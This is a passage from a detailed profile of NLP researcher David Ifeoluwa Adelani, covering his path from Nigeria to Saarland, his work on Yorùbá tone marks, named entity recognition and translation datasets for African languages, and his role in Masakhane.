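# David Ifeoluwa Adelani: his career and research, from Nigeria and Saarland University to McGill and Mila

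## Who is David Adelani, and how did he come to work on language technology?

David Ifeoluwa Adelani is a Nigerian computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), which enables programs to handle human language, for example by translating or answering questions. He builds datasets, tests and models for languages that these programs handle poorly, most of them African. Since August 2024 he has been an assistant professor at McGill University in Montreal and a core academic member of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which comes with research funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. His profile page at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that made him an AI2050 fellow in 2025, also lists him as an IVADO Professor, a title from a Montreal research consortium, and a director of the Masakhane Research Foundation,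 a grassroots organisation for NLP research on African languages.

### How a language with millions of speakers can lack data

Most NLP programs learn from examples. In named entity recognition (NER), for instance, a program marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. To build one, developers traditionally have people mark the names by hand in thousands of sentences, then train a model to reproduce their marking. Such labelled text is expensive to make, and most languages have none.

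Pretrained language models reduce the need for labelled data. Developers first train such a model on a very large amount of unlabelled text, using an exercise whose answers are already in the text. For BERT, a 2018 model, Google hid 15 per cent of the word pieces at random and trained the model to predict them from the words on either side. The GPT models, forerunners of today's chatbots, learned to predict the next word from the words before it. A model that does either exercise well has learned a fair amount of grammar and meaning, so developers can adapt it to NER or another task with much less labelled data. This is a form of transfer learning, which uses what a model learned from one language or task to improve its performance on another with less data. To transfer between languages, developers can pretrain one model on a hundred languages, adapt it with labelled English sentences, and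 then run it on Yorùbá, sometimes with no labelled Yorùbá.

All of this still depends on unlabelled text, and there the differences between languages are enormous. A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or labelled data, however many people speak it. Adelani (2022), in *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, his doctoral thesis, set speaker numbers beside the size of a large filtered collection of web text. English had about 3.3 million megabytes in that collection. Some African languages compare as follows:

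| Language | Native speakers (millions) | Web text (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 7 | 3,040 |
| Somali | 22 | 1,560 |
| Hausa | 51 | 420 |
| Yorùbá | 44 | 140 |
| Igbo | 31 | 60 |

English had nearly 24,000 times as much text as Yorùbá. Afrikaans, which has less than a sixth as many native speakers as Yorùbá, had more than twenty times as much. These figures overstate how much usable text the smaller collections contain, because much of what automatic filters label as an African language is of poor quality. A cleaner collection drawn from the same kind of web archive held 24.7 kilobytes of Yorùbá, roughly the length of a magazine article.

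Adelani's explanation in the thesis is partly historical. English, French and Portuguese remained the languages of school, government and business after independence, and schools often punished pupils for speaking their own languages. Many people never learned to write the language they speak at home. Others could write it but had no keyboard with the right letters, and few NLP researchers came from the places where these languages are spoken. Technological support for a language ultimately depends on how much its community publishes online, in Africa or elsewhere. IVADO's *Making Invisible Languages Exist* (2026) compares Hausa with Estonian, which has about one million speakers but better technological support. Adelani puts more weight on who makes the choices: "Someone in San Francisco decides which languages matter," he told the consortium.

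### From Abeokuta to Saarbrücken

Adelani was born in Abeokuta, a city in Nigeria's Yorùbá-speaking south-west. In an interview for AIhub's *New voices in AI* (2022), he described growing up where people used Yorùbá and English side by side, and where sermons and government broadcasts needed interpreters. He connected that experience with his later interest in translation, but his first studies did not reflect it.

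According to his CV, Adelani studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Federal University of Agriculture, Abeokuta, from 2006 to 2010. His thesis, supervised by Adesina Sodiya, was on securing electronic voting with a form of ElGamal encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key read it. His earliest listed publication is a 2011 conference paper on e-voting, written with Sodiya and a third colleague.

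In April 2011 he started work as a junior consultant at NCR Nigeria, the local arm of the American cash machine maker. In July 2012 he moved to the federal communications ministry, where he led the database group and earned two professional certificates in Oracle's database software. He was still on the ministry's staff when he began a master's degree at the African University of Science and Technology in Abuja in July 2013, on a full scholarship from the Nelson Mandela Institute. He did his first recorded work on neural networks there, under Mamadou Kaba Traoré. He built a platform for training them and making predictions with them inside DEVS, a simulation framework that describes a system as components that change state when events reach them. He and Traoré also published a journal article on using DEVS to make neural networks easier to reuse and to connect with other software.

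He finished the degree in December 2014 and left for Saarbrücken, in south-western Germany, the following year. His CV lists his doctoral studies from January 2015, but it also lists him at the ministry until April, when his scholarship from the Saarbrücken Graduate School of Computer Science began, so he probably moved in April. He calls the years to 2018 the preparatory phase, when he took courses and held research jobs before working on the dissertation itself. From August 2016 he worked as a research assistant on user interfaces at DFKI, the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence. In March 2017 he moved to the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, where he stayed until the end of 2018.

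At the Max Planck Institute he studied behaviour on social media. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale, Adelani and colleagues, 2019) estimates the age and gender of Twitter users in 32 languages, so that researchers can correct for the groups that Twitter over-represents. *Estimating community feedback effect on topic choice in social media* (Adelani, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2020) estimates that comments and retweets influence what 33 per cent of active Reddit users and 14 per cent of active Twitter users post about next.

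Adelani worked on machine-generated text during an internship at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) adapted the smallest version of GPT-2 to Amazon and Yelp reviews. They used it to generate new reviews from a real one, then used a BERT classifier to keep those with the positive or negative tone they wanted. Readers shown one real review and three fakes picked the real one about as often as they would have by guessing. Three automatic detectors did better than the readers but still missed many fakes.

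Adelani has given different dates for this internship. *CV*, a page on his website, lists it as April to September 2021, but one version of his full CV lists January to April 2019 and a newer version lists February to April 2019. For the fake-review work, 2019 must be right, because the paper appeared that July and the institute's magazine, NII Today, described the experiment that September in *Tackling Fakes* (2019).

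### The missing tone marks

Adelani had come to Saarbrücken to do image processing. He told AIhub that he changed his mind because of an NLP course taught by Dietrich Klakow, who later supervised his doctorate. In a seminar with Klakow's group, he also read about word2vec, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. He found the idea novel and needed some time to understand it. By the summer of 2017, he was a teaching assistant on Klakow's statistical NLP course.

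He first planned to apply NLP to social science, which fitted the work at the Max Planck Institute. An undated profile from those years, Data Science Nigeria's *David Adelani*, already mentions an interest in collecting data on under-represented languages. In 2018 he chose a problem in his mother tongue.

Yorùbá is tonal, so the pitch of a syllable is part of the word. The standard spelling shows a low tone with a grave accent (à) and a high tone with an acute one (á), and usually leaves a mid tone bare. Dots under certain letters mark different sounds, so that *sá* means "run" and *ṣá* means "fade". Gali and Muhammad (2026), in *Yo-ByT5*, illustrate what hangs on the accents with a single string of four letters:

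- *igbá* (mid, high): calabash
- *ìgbà* (low, low): time
- *ìgbá* (low, high): garden egg, a kind of aubergine
- *igba* (mid, mid): two hundred

Most electronic Yorùbá text lacks accents, because devices and software have long made them hard to type. Without accents, *ra igba* could mean to buy a calabash, a garden egg or two hundred of something.

Orife (2018), in *Attentive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Diacritic Restoration of Yorùbá Language Text*, measured the ambiguity on about a million words of properly marked text. About 85 per cent of the words carried marks. After Orife removed the marks, 32 per cent of the distinct spellings could stand for two or more words, as could 64 per cent of the one-syllable spellings. This affects verbs most, since most Yorùbá verbs have one syllable. A human reader can usually recover the meaning from context, but a speech synthesiser has to give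 every syllable a pitch, and a translation program has to translate *igba* correctly as either a vegetable or a number.

A dictionary alone cannot repair the text, because the right marks depend on the neighbouring words. Some tones change with the grammar. The verb *tà*, "sell", has a low tone on its own but a mid tone before a noun object, as in *o ta iṣu*, "he sells yams".

Adelani thought that "this is like a machine translation problem", with unmarked Yorùbá as the source language and marked Yorùbá as the target. An ordinary translation system needs sentences that people have translated, but a short script can produce these training pairs from marked text. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, lets a program store *à* as a plain *a* followed by a separate accent. The script converts the text to that form, deletes the accents and dots, and keeps the stripped sentence as the source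 and the original as the target. A sequence-to-sequence model, a neural network that reads one string of words and writes another, then trains on the pairs. Because it reads the whole sentence before writing, it can choose each word's marks based on the other words. In one test sentence, the unmarked word *si* occurs three times, and the trained model marked all three correctly.

That test sentence comes from Orife, who had the same idea as Adelani and published it first. "Someone was faster than me," Adelani said, laughing. The two then began working together, and much work remained. Orife's best model had restored 95 per cent of words correctly, but more than nine-tenths of the text behind that figure came from an online Bible. *Improving Yorùbá Diacritic Restoration* (Orife, Adélaní and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier model trained on the same text had a word error rate of 58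 per cent on news stories.

Their remedy was more varied text, including interviews, proverbs, short stories and scanned books. Correcting the scan of one 20,000-word novel took an expert two weeks of part-time work. With all the new material, the error rate fell to about 20 per cent. Most of that gain came from adding one corpus of 143,000 words, which brought the rate down to 33 per cent. Adding 11.5 million words from Jehovah's Witness publications, after all the other new sources, lowered it by about another 11 points, so variety helped far more per word than volume did.

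The problem is still unsolved. In October 2026, Gali and Muhammad compared seven systems, five of them from the account on which Adelani shares his models. The best of those five and their own new model did equally well, each putting wrong marks on about one in ten of the letters that should carry them. A large language model (LLM), a very large pretrained model of the kind behind chatbots, got 28 per cent wrong. This is weak evidence about LLMs in general, because they tested only one, a freely downloadable model, with a single prompt.

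Adelani joined Klakow's group as a doctoral researcher in January 2019. By his own account, he had little experience of NLP research at the time. Klakow encouraged him to write his dissertation on African languages.

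## What did he research at Saarland University with Dietrich Klakow?

Klakow leads Saarland's Spoken Language Systems group, where two EU-funded projects supported Adelani's doctorate. COMPRISE developed voice technology that protects users' privacy, and ROXANNE developed speech and text analysis for criminal investigations. Adelani thanks Klakow for his mentorship and guidance in the thesis acknowledgements, and he told AIhub that Klakow was one of his biggest inspirations. Klakow co-wrote at least four of the seven papers behind the thesis, one of which uses a method he published in 2018 with Michael Hedderich, another researcher in the group.

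The thesis is dated 2022, and Adelani defended it on 27 June 2023. Klakow, Alexander Fraser and Benoît Sagot reviewed it, and Vera Demberg chaired the committee. Adelani passed summa cum laude, the highest grade, and later received the Dr. Eduard Martin Prize, a Saarland award for outstanding dissertations.

### Privacy first

Adelani began by asking what a text reveals about its writer. A classifier can often infer gender or race from a single sentence, even when a human reader notices nothing. In *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation*, Adelani, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to remove such clues by using a ready-made model to translate each English sentence into another language and back. "Thank u papi", whose last word suggests a Latino writer, became "Thank you dad" when translated through Chinese, but kept "papi" when translated through French.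 They measured the effect with F1, a score out of 100 that drops when a system misses items or labels them wrongly. On a dataset labelled by race, translation through Chinese lowered the classifier's F1 from 89 to 67. The text remained useful for other purposes, since F1 for recognising positive and negative sentiment fell only from 75 to 72. The protection was partial, and a phrase like "me and my husband" survives translation unchanged. Rival methods that rewrote sentences in a different style hid race much better, in one case cutting F1 to 14, but they damaged meaning and grammar so much that the team considered them impractical.

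The privacy project also introduced Adelani to NER. He told AIhub that when he turned to African languages, he found they lacked the labelled text that researchers routinely used for NER in English.

### Clean text against web text

Unlabelled text was also a problem. Around 2020, many NLP systems still started from word vectors, the lists of numbers that word2vec and its successors produce. Facebook, now Meta, offered ready-made vectors for hundreds of languages, including Yorùbá and Twi, the most widely spoken indigenous language of Ghana. Jesujoba Alabi, Kwabena Amponsah-Kaakyire, Adelani and Cristina España-Bonet examined the vectors for these two languages. The larger Yorùbá set had about 151,000 words, but roughly 135,000 of them belonged to other languages, mostly English, French and Arabic. The Twi set had only 935 words.

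The four researchers then collected better text and trained their own vectors. To compare the results, native speakers translated a standard English test of 353 word pairs, each with a human rating of how similar the two words are. The score is the correlation between these ratings and the closeness of each pair's vectors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Training text | Yorùbá | Twi |
|---|---|---|
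| Facebook's vectors, Wikipedia | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Facebook's vectors, Wikipedia and web crawl | 0.07 | none available |
| Small clean collection | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Small clean collection plus some noisy text | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Everything collected | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Adding more text helped only when the text was of good quality. For Yorùbá, news stories with faulty tone marks lowered the score slightly, while ten million properly marked words from Jehovah's Witness publications raised it. Some 15 million words from the Twi versions of those publications, which mixed dialects and contained many spelling errors, brought no improvement. The best Twi score, 0.44, came from just 742,000 words and a method that also learns a vector for each letter. Facebook had used somewhat different training settings, so the text may not explain the whole gain. English vectors reached 0.78 on the original test, about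 twice the best Yorùbá score.

As part of his work on this study, Adelani experimented with multilingual BERT. He built a small NER dataset from 26,000 words of Yorùbá news and adapted the model to it, which gave an F1 of only 27. He then tried continued pre-training, or further training of an existing model on unlabelled text. After he trained BERT to predict hidden words in the curated Yorùbá collection, the same adaptation gave an F1 of 56, and a vocabulary made only from Yorùbá raised it to 60.

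### Labels from lists and rules

The Yorùbá named entity recognition dataset had 709 training sentences, far too few for a good system. In *Distant Supervision and Noisy Label Learning for Low Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2020), Adelani, Hedderich and colleagues tested whether automatic labels could make up for the shortage in Yorùbá and Hausa.

For names, their program looked up each word in lists and gave it the matching label. Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, had four million names of people in English but only 32,000 in Yorùbá, many of them Western, so the team added lists of Nigerian names. The program then found 39 per cent of the people named in the training text, up from 25 per cent. For dates, a Yorùbá speaker wrote rules around eleven keywords such as *ọjọ́* (day) and *ọdún* (year). The automatic labels were quick to make but often wrong, with F1 scores against the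 hand-made labels of 62 for places, 48 for dates and 22 each for people and organisations.

A model trained on such labels also learns their errors. Hedderich and Klakow's method reduces this problem with a small table that records how often the automatic process turns each correct label into each of the others, for example how often it leaves a person's name unmarked. The method estimates these frequencies from text that has both correct and automatic labels. With four types of entity and a label for all other words, the table has 25 numbers. When the model trains on automatically labelled text, it predicts the correct label, and the table converts this prediction into the label that the lists and rules would probably have given. The training program compares the converted prediction with the label they actually gave, so errors that the table accounts for have less influence on what the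 model learns.

Adding automatic labels to 1,000 or 2,000 hand-labelled words more than doubled the F1 score of a small neural network. Most of this gain came from the extra labels, and the table added only a little. For Hausa, the team had limited access to data and tested only people's names. Replacing half of the hand-made labels with automatic ones cut F1 from 57 to 42, and a related method of handling errors raised it to 51.

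BERT, about 70 times larger than the small network, did better throughout. Automatic labels helped it when hand-labelled text was very scarce, but made it worse once it could outperform the lists and rules on its own. Its best Yorùbá score was 66, compared with about 90 for English systems at the time.

Better pretrained models saved more labelling work. After building the hand-labelled MasakhaNER datasets with Masakhane, Adelani compared two systems across 21 languages. One used XLM-R, a Facebook model pretrained on 100 languages, eight of them African. It reached an average score of 80 with 2,000 labelled sentences per language, while the other, a network built on word vectors, needed 4,000.

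### One model for seventeen languages

Continued pre-training had worked for Yorùbá, and other researchers had reported similar gains elsewhere, but every language needed its own copy of the model. The smaller version of XLM-R has 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so separate copies for thirteen languages have about 3.5 billion in total. Specialising a copy in one language also makes it less useful for transfer to others.

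Alabi, Adelani and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Pre-trained Language Models to African Languages via Multilingual Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, trained a single copy on many languages at once. They chose the 17 African languages with the most text available, from Amharic with 1,300 megabytes down to Naija, or Nigerian Pidgin, with 55. They added English, French and Arabic, which are widely spoken in Africa and have plenty of labelled data to transfer from. The model went through the whole collection three times. The result was AfroXLMR, which they compared with the original XLM-R and with separate copies for each language. These are the average F1 scores for the 270-million-parameter version:

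| Task | Languages tested | XLM-R | One copy per language | AfroXLMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NER | 13 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 81.8 |
| News topics | 11 | 74.6 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| Sentiment | 6 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 72.8 |

The shared model scored within half a point of the separate copies on every task, and in the NER test it needed a thirteenth of the storage. It also improved on languages outside the collection, with NER scores rising from 79.7 to 82.9 in Luganda and from 63.9 to 67.4 in Wolof. With a version of XLM-R twice the size, the shared model averaged 83.4, slightly above the separate copies' 83.2.

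Alabi and colleagues also wanted a model that people without powerful computers could run. Much of XLM-R's size comes from its vocabulary, which includes entries for many scripts that African languages do not use. The team removed most of these entries before the extra training, which cut the model to 140 million parameters and lowered its NER score by about one point. The Amharic score fell by six points because the smaller vocabulary covered its script poorly, and the team found no selection of entries that suited every language.

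Continued pre-training is still in use in 2026: Adelani's group at McGill has applied it to large language models in its AfriqueLLM project.

### Translation beyond the Bible

Machine translation between Yorùbá and English lacked text on varied subjects. The largest Yorùbá–English collection then available had about 460,000 sentence pairs, all from Jehovah's Witness publications, and the Bible supplied another 31,000. In 2021 Adelani, Dana Ruiter, Alabi and five colleagues released MENYO-20k, with 20,100 pairs from news, TED talks, proverbs, software, a book, a film and other sources. Translators and native speakers checked the translations and corrected the tone marks.

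The team used about half of the pairs for training and the rest for development and testing. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation. A model trained on the religious text scored 8.1 from English into Yorùbá, and adding MENYO-20k's 10,000 training pairs brought the best score to 12.4. Google Translate scored 3.7.

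The lead over Google came mostly from tone marks, which Google often left out. BLEU counts a word with a missing mark as wrong. When the team restored the marks automatically, Google's score rose to 10.6. Four Yorùbá speakers also rated 100 sentences from each of three systems on a scale of 1 to 5. For meaning, they gave Google 3.69 and the better of the team's two systems 3.58, not a significant difference. For tone marks and dots, they gave Google 1.74 and the team's system 4.90. Google led on BLEU, 22.4 to 18.2, when translating from Yorùbá into English, which needs no tone marks.

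Few African languages had as many as 20,000 sentence pairs outside religious texts. Adelani and 44 co-authors, many of them from Masakhane, therefore studied how useful a few thousand pairs could be for machine translation. Over one to four months, professional translators translated 1,500 to 8,000 sentences per language from local newspapers in English or French. The Lacuna Fund, which finances datasets for machine learning, supported the work. The new translations, together with existing news translations for some languages, became MAFAND-MT, a news collection in 21 African languages.

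The team trained several existing models on the news sentences. The best was M2M-100, Meta's translation model for 100 languages. Across the 16 languages with training data, it averaged a BLEU score of 15.5 when translating into the African language. A model the team trained from scratch on the same news plus all the religious text averaged 11.1. The researchers also varied the amount of news for three language pairs, and 2,500 sentences were enough for M2M-100 to outperform the model trained from scratch. One of these pairs included Bambara, a language spoken in Mali that was not in M2M-100's original training data.

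Religious text still helped if training ended on news. Training M2M-100 on both and then again on news alone raised its average to 16.7. When trained only on religious text, the model used biblical language in its translations. Given a Luganda sentence about the world's first full novel, it wrote of "a full scroll of the first in all the earth". After training on news as well, it wrote "a complete book". Continued pre-training had mixed results for two general models, raising mT5's average from 7.3 to 8.6 but lowering mBART50's from 13.5 to 12.1.

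Some languages gained almost nothing. M2M-100 never scored above 3.1 when translating into Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon, or above 1.1 into Mossi, spoken mainly in Burkina Faso. Unlike with MENYO-20k, the team did not have people rate the translations, so Adelani makes no claim about their absolute quality. He warns that the English and French output can be fluent enough for a reader to miss errors of grammar and logic, and that the models may carry over biases from the web text used to train M2M-100.

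All this work was on written text, but many of Africa's more than 2,000 languages are only spoken. In his thesis, Adelani listed speech as one of four priorities for future research, along with more labelled datasets, more efficient models for African languages, and basic tools such as keyboards and spell-checkers. He had already told AIhub in January 2022 that he wanted to work more on speech because it could reach people who had never been to school.

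## What is his role in Masakhane, and with whom does he work?

Adelani built his best-known datasets with Masakhane. Jade Abbott and Laura Martinus, who had already published together on NLP for African languages, founded the community in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African machine learning researchers. Masakhane means "we build together" in isiZulu. *Masakhane* (2020) lists the mathematical symbol ∀ ("for all") as its first author to represent the whole community, followed by the individual authors' names in random order.

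Masakhane's researchers began with machine translation, where the shortage of people was as serious as the shortage of text. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, cite a count in which 5 of the 2,695 author affiliations at the five major NLP conferences in a single year were African institutions. A translation system needs people to write texts, translate them, select the training data, train the model and judge its output. For African languages, the people who selected the data and judged the output often did not speak the language, so they could not recognise a bad translation. Masakhane therefore uses participatory research, in which speakers of a language help to design, build and publish the datasets and models.

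Anyone can join Masakhane, whatever their qualifications. Members talk on Slack, share code on GitHub and meet by video every week. They vote on the agenda and publish the notes for anyone who misses a meeting. Tutorials show newcomers how to train a small translation model on Google's computers through a web browser, so someone who joins hoping to translate school materials may end up training a model.

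Masakhane had 144 participants in February 2020, according to *Lanfrica* (2020), and more than 400 by that autumn. In January 2022 Adelani told AIhub that over 1,000 people had joined the Slack workspace and about 100 were active. The weekly calls were still running in December 2025, and by then there was also a Masakhane Research Foundation. Masakhane now awards grants too. In February 2026 its Masakhane Hub gave US$430,000 to a team led by Shamsuddeen Muhammad, one of Adelani's closest collaborators, for a guide to open data and a platform for labelling text.

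Adelani joined Masakhane during the first AfricaNLP workshop, in 2020, to which he and Orife had submitted their work on Yorùbá tone marks. He reviewed papers for the workshop that year and the next, helped to organise it in 2022 and 2023, and co-edited its 2026 proceedings. His CV from about early 2024 lists him as one of the foundation's directors.

### From one language to ten

Adelani first wanted to make an NER dataset for Yorùbá. When he proposed it at a weekly meeting, he recalled on The Good Robot podcast (*Datasets for African Languages with David Adelani*), many people wanted to do the same for their own languages. Adelani, Abbott and colleagues (2021) released the resulting dataset in *MasakhaNER*, with about 26,700 labelled sentences in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Luo, Nigerian Pidgin, Swahili, Wolof and Yorùbá. Adelani said on the podcast that more than 40 people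 had labelled the text, but the paper's figures for each language add up to 38.

The team chose languages that had many speakers, online news and volunteers to label it. They took the text from local outlets, such as Ramogi FM for Luo and Bukedde for Luganda, so that it would include names that speakers cared about. Most languages have 2,500 to 3,200 sentences, but Luo has only 921.

Annotators learned the task from a guide written for an English NER competition. They marked people, places, organisations and dates. The team replaced the standard English dataset's "miscellaneous" label with dates because the label's vague definition might cause disagreement among non-experts.

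One sentence, about the Emir of Kano honouring a man named Zhang who had spent 18 years in Nigeria, shows why a system designed for English may struggle with the ten languages. They spell "Nigeria" in six ways. Igbo, Wolof and Yorùbá write 18 in words, which makes the date longer. Amharic has its own script with no capital letters, so a program cannot use capitals to find names.

To check the labels, the team calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For whole names and dates, every language scored at least 0.96, and four scored exactly 1.

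These scores are a poor measure of how often annotators agreed when they worked alone, because they discussed and corrected their differences in workshops before the team calculated the scores. In the four languages with perfect scores, pairs of annotators had instructions to settle every conflict between themselves. In the larger dataset that followed, discussion raised kappa for Nigerian Pidgin from 0.65 to 0.97. The high scores show that the annotators reached a consensus, which is useful in a dataset meant for training and testing.

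The team then trained several models on 70 per cent of the sentences, used 10 per cent for development and tested on the remaining 20 per cent. A small network without pretraining averaged an F1 of 69. XLM-R averaged 79, and continued pretraining in each language raised its average to 83, with scores ranging from 68 for Wolof to 91 for Hausa. Names that had not appeared in the training text lowered the scores of the pretrained models by about 5 points, and names or dates of four or more words lowered them by 16 to 20.

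One experiment changed the direction of Adelani's research. The team trained XLM-R on labelled sentences in one language, then tested it on six others in which it had seen none. English, the usual source language for transfer, was a poor choice for these languages. Training on about 14,000 English sentences gave an average F1 of 37, while training on about 1,900 Hausa sentences gave 53.

The paper won the best paper award at the 2021 AfricaNLP workshop, and Adelani told AIhub in January 2022 that it was his most memorable research experience.

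### Which language to transfer from

Adelani's first grant for a dataset was US$2,000 in 2020, for MENYO-20k. In May 2021, he and Peter Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda began a Masakhane project with US$156,500 from the Lacuna Fund, which the Rockefeller Foundation, Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre had set up. The grant was for labelling names and parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and led to MasakhaNER 2.0 and a companion dataset, MasakhaPOS.

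*MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) covers 20 languages, with 4,800 to 11,000 sentences in each. Nine of the languages come from the first dataset and eleven are new, including isiZulu, isiXhosa and chiShona from southern Africa, a region the first dataset did not cover. Amharic was in the first dataset but not the second, so Adelani's thesis, which counts both, gives 21 languages.

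The work was also more organised. Each language had a coordinator, who first labelled 100 English sentences for the organisers to check and then trained three native speakers. The annotators earned $10 an hour and labelled about 200 sentences in that time. A program then flagged probable mistakes, such as a word that annotators nearly always marked as part of a name but had left unmarked in one place. Reviewing the flagged words was voluntary, and only 10 of the 20 language teams corrected them all.

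To study transfer, the researchers gathered NER datasets in 42 languages, including their own 20. They trained a separate copy of one pretrained model on each, then tested every copy on the 20 African languages. These are some of the F1 scores, with the best source language in brackets:

| Language tested | Trained on English | Trained on the best other language | Trained on the language itself |
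|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa | 24.5 | 83.7 (isiZulu) | 90.8 |
| chiShona | 37.1 | 77.5 (isiZulu) | 96.0 |
| Yorùbá | 40.4 | 50.3 (Hausa) | 88.3 |
| Swahili | 87.9 | 88.7 (German) | 94.6 |
| Average of all 20 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 87.3 |

Choosing the best source language instead of English raised the average by 14 points. The gain was greatest in isiXhosa, chiShona and isiZulu, which put the capital letter of a name after a prefix, as in "isiXhosa". A model that has learned from English to look for capitals at the start of a word probably misses many of these names. African languages were not always good sources. Ghomálá' had the worst average of the 42 source languages, and Swahili gained slightly more from German than from any African language.

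The 14-point gain is also a best case, because the researchers identified each best source language by looking at the test scores. Someone starting on a new language would have to guess. The team tried a program that predicts the best source from clues such as the distance between the places where two languages are spoken and the number of names their datasets share. Training on its first choices gave an average score of 64.2, which was about half the possible gain over English. Training on its top two choices together raised the average to 69.8.

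Labelling a little text in the language itself is a strong alternative to transfer. With 500 labelled sentences, the model scored above 75 on average. One person can label that many in about two and a half hours, which costs $25 at the project's rate. Transfer matters most where nobody is available to label text. Adelani gave AIhub the example of a European company that needs a Cameroonian language while a conflict makes its speakers hard to reach. The researchers tested transfer only for names in news text, so the best source may differ for other tasks.

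Adelani led a second Lacuna Fund project for Masakhane, worth US$207,814, from July 2023 to March 2024. It paid for benchmarks and data for conversational AI, meaning programs that respond to spoken or typed requests. INJONGO, a 2025 dataset by Adelani, Alabi and others, contains data of this kind. Native speakers of 16 African languages wrote its requests about banking, travel, home and dining, so the examples did not have to come from English.

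### Unpaid work and its critics

Adelani told The Good Robot that earlier projects on African languages had often collected text from the web without involving any speakers. When speakers took part, they often weren't properly paid or credited in publications. Masakhane had a similar problem, since the annotators of the first MasakhaNER were volunteers, some of whom gave 10 or 20 hours. Adelani found it hard to keep them motivated, so he sent encouraging messages and joined weekly sessions for languages he did not speak. He reasoned that he could spare half an hour for people who were giving much more. He found that a conference deadline helped most, because the volunteers knew their names would be on the paper.

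Masakhane at first compensated annotators with authorship, and all the annotators for the first MasakhaNER paper are among its 61 authors. It began paying annotators when it received Lacuna funding. MasakhaNER 2.0 had three annotators for each of 20 languages, or about 60 people, but the paper has only 45 authors, so some annotators were apparently paid but not listed as authors.

*Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* (2021) describes Masakhane's success as "unparalleled" but recommends more discussion with communities before researchers set their goals. Speakers may not know enough about the available technology to judge what would help them. Masakhane has less need of this discussion because its members are often speakers themselves, but people with the time and training to join an online research group may want different things from their neighbours. Adelani has taken part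 in at least one wider consultation. His CV lists a 2023 article, led by Kathleen Siminyu, on consulting stakeholders about a roadmap for African language technologies.

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) use Masakhane as one of three case studies in *Power to the People?* and warn that those who already have data and computing power may benefit more than the languages' speakers. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, which have large amounts of both. Pay and authorship do not easily answer this objection, because an open dataset is available to a large laboratory as well as to a start-up in Kano. Adelani hopes that African entrepreneurs will build on the work. When people in Nigeria ask him whether it can create jobs, he replies that it can if someone starts a company around it. He told AIhub in 2022, however, that this was not his own focus.

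### The people he works with most

On 1 May 2026 the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP papers, listed Jesujoba Alabi and Shamsuddeen Muhammad as Adelani's most frequent co-authors, with 19 shared papers each. Idris Abdulmumin followed with 13, Klakow with 12, Anuoluwapo Aremu with 11 and Pontus Stenetorp of University College London with 10. These counts are only a rough guide, because they leave out papers outside the Anthology, list some people separately under different spellings of their names, and give a paper with 60 authors the same weight as one with four.

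Alabi has worked with Adelani since the 2020 study of Yorùbá and Twi word vectors, and was joint first author with him on AfroXLMR. Alabi also helped proofread Adelani's thesis. In 2025 they published AFRIDOC-MT, a set of 605 health and technology articles translated from English into five African languages, for testing whether systems can translate whole documents.

Muhammad specialises in opinion, emotion and abuse in online text. He led AfriHate, in which native speakers labelled tweets in 15 African languages for hate speech and abuse, and BRIGHTER, which covers emotions in 28 languages from several continents. Adelani and Abdulmumin worked on both. Muhammad has been at Imperial College London since 2024 and was general chair of the 2026 AfricaNLP workshop. In February 2026, OpenAI funded a project he is running with Adelani and others on mental health safety across languages and cultures.

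Aremu worked on both MasakhaNER datasets and was the first author of a Yorùbá reading comprehension dataset with Alabi and Adelani. Israel Abebe Azime, who has co-written six papers with Adelani, was at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences when the first MasakhaNER appeared. In his thesis, Adelani thanks Azime as one of the coordinators who supervised data collection and labelling. Azime later worked on INJONGO and AFRIDOC-MT.

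Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University shares only two papers with Adelani in the count, but was a leading author on both MasakhaNER studies. Adelani met him and Sebastian Ruder through Masakhane and thanks both as mentors in his thesis. He had also learned from their blogs, which he told AIhub helped simplify technical papers. Ruder, who was at DeepMind and then Google Research during the MasakhaNER work, shares eight papers with Adelani, including datasets for sentiment and question answering.

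Adelani has kept working with his Saarland collaborators since his doctorate. In *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025), published more than two years after he defended his thesis, Alabi, Hedderich, Adelani and Klakow surveyed 884 papers from the previous five years. They link the recent growth in research on African languages to new multilingual datasets, community groups and better funding. Adelani and Alabi are both members of Masakhane, so they were partly assessing a movement they had helped to build.

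## How did he get to McGill and Mila, and what does his group do there?

Adelani left Saarland nine months before he defended his thesis. In September 2022 he became University College London's first DeepMind Academic Fellow. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind funds these fellowships at several British universities, particularly for early-career researchers from groups underrepresented in AI. The University of Cambridge says the programme is meant to help them move from postdoctoral work to full academic posts or other leading research roles. Muhammad later took up a three-year fellowship from the same programme at Imperial College London, according to Idle, in *Computing welcomes Dr. Shamsuddeen Muhammad as Google DeepMind Academic Fellow*.

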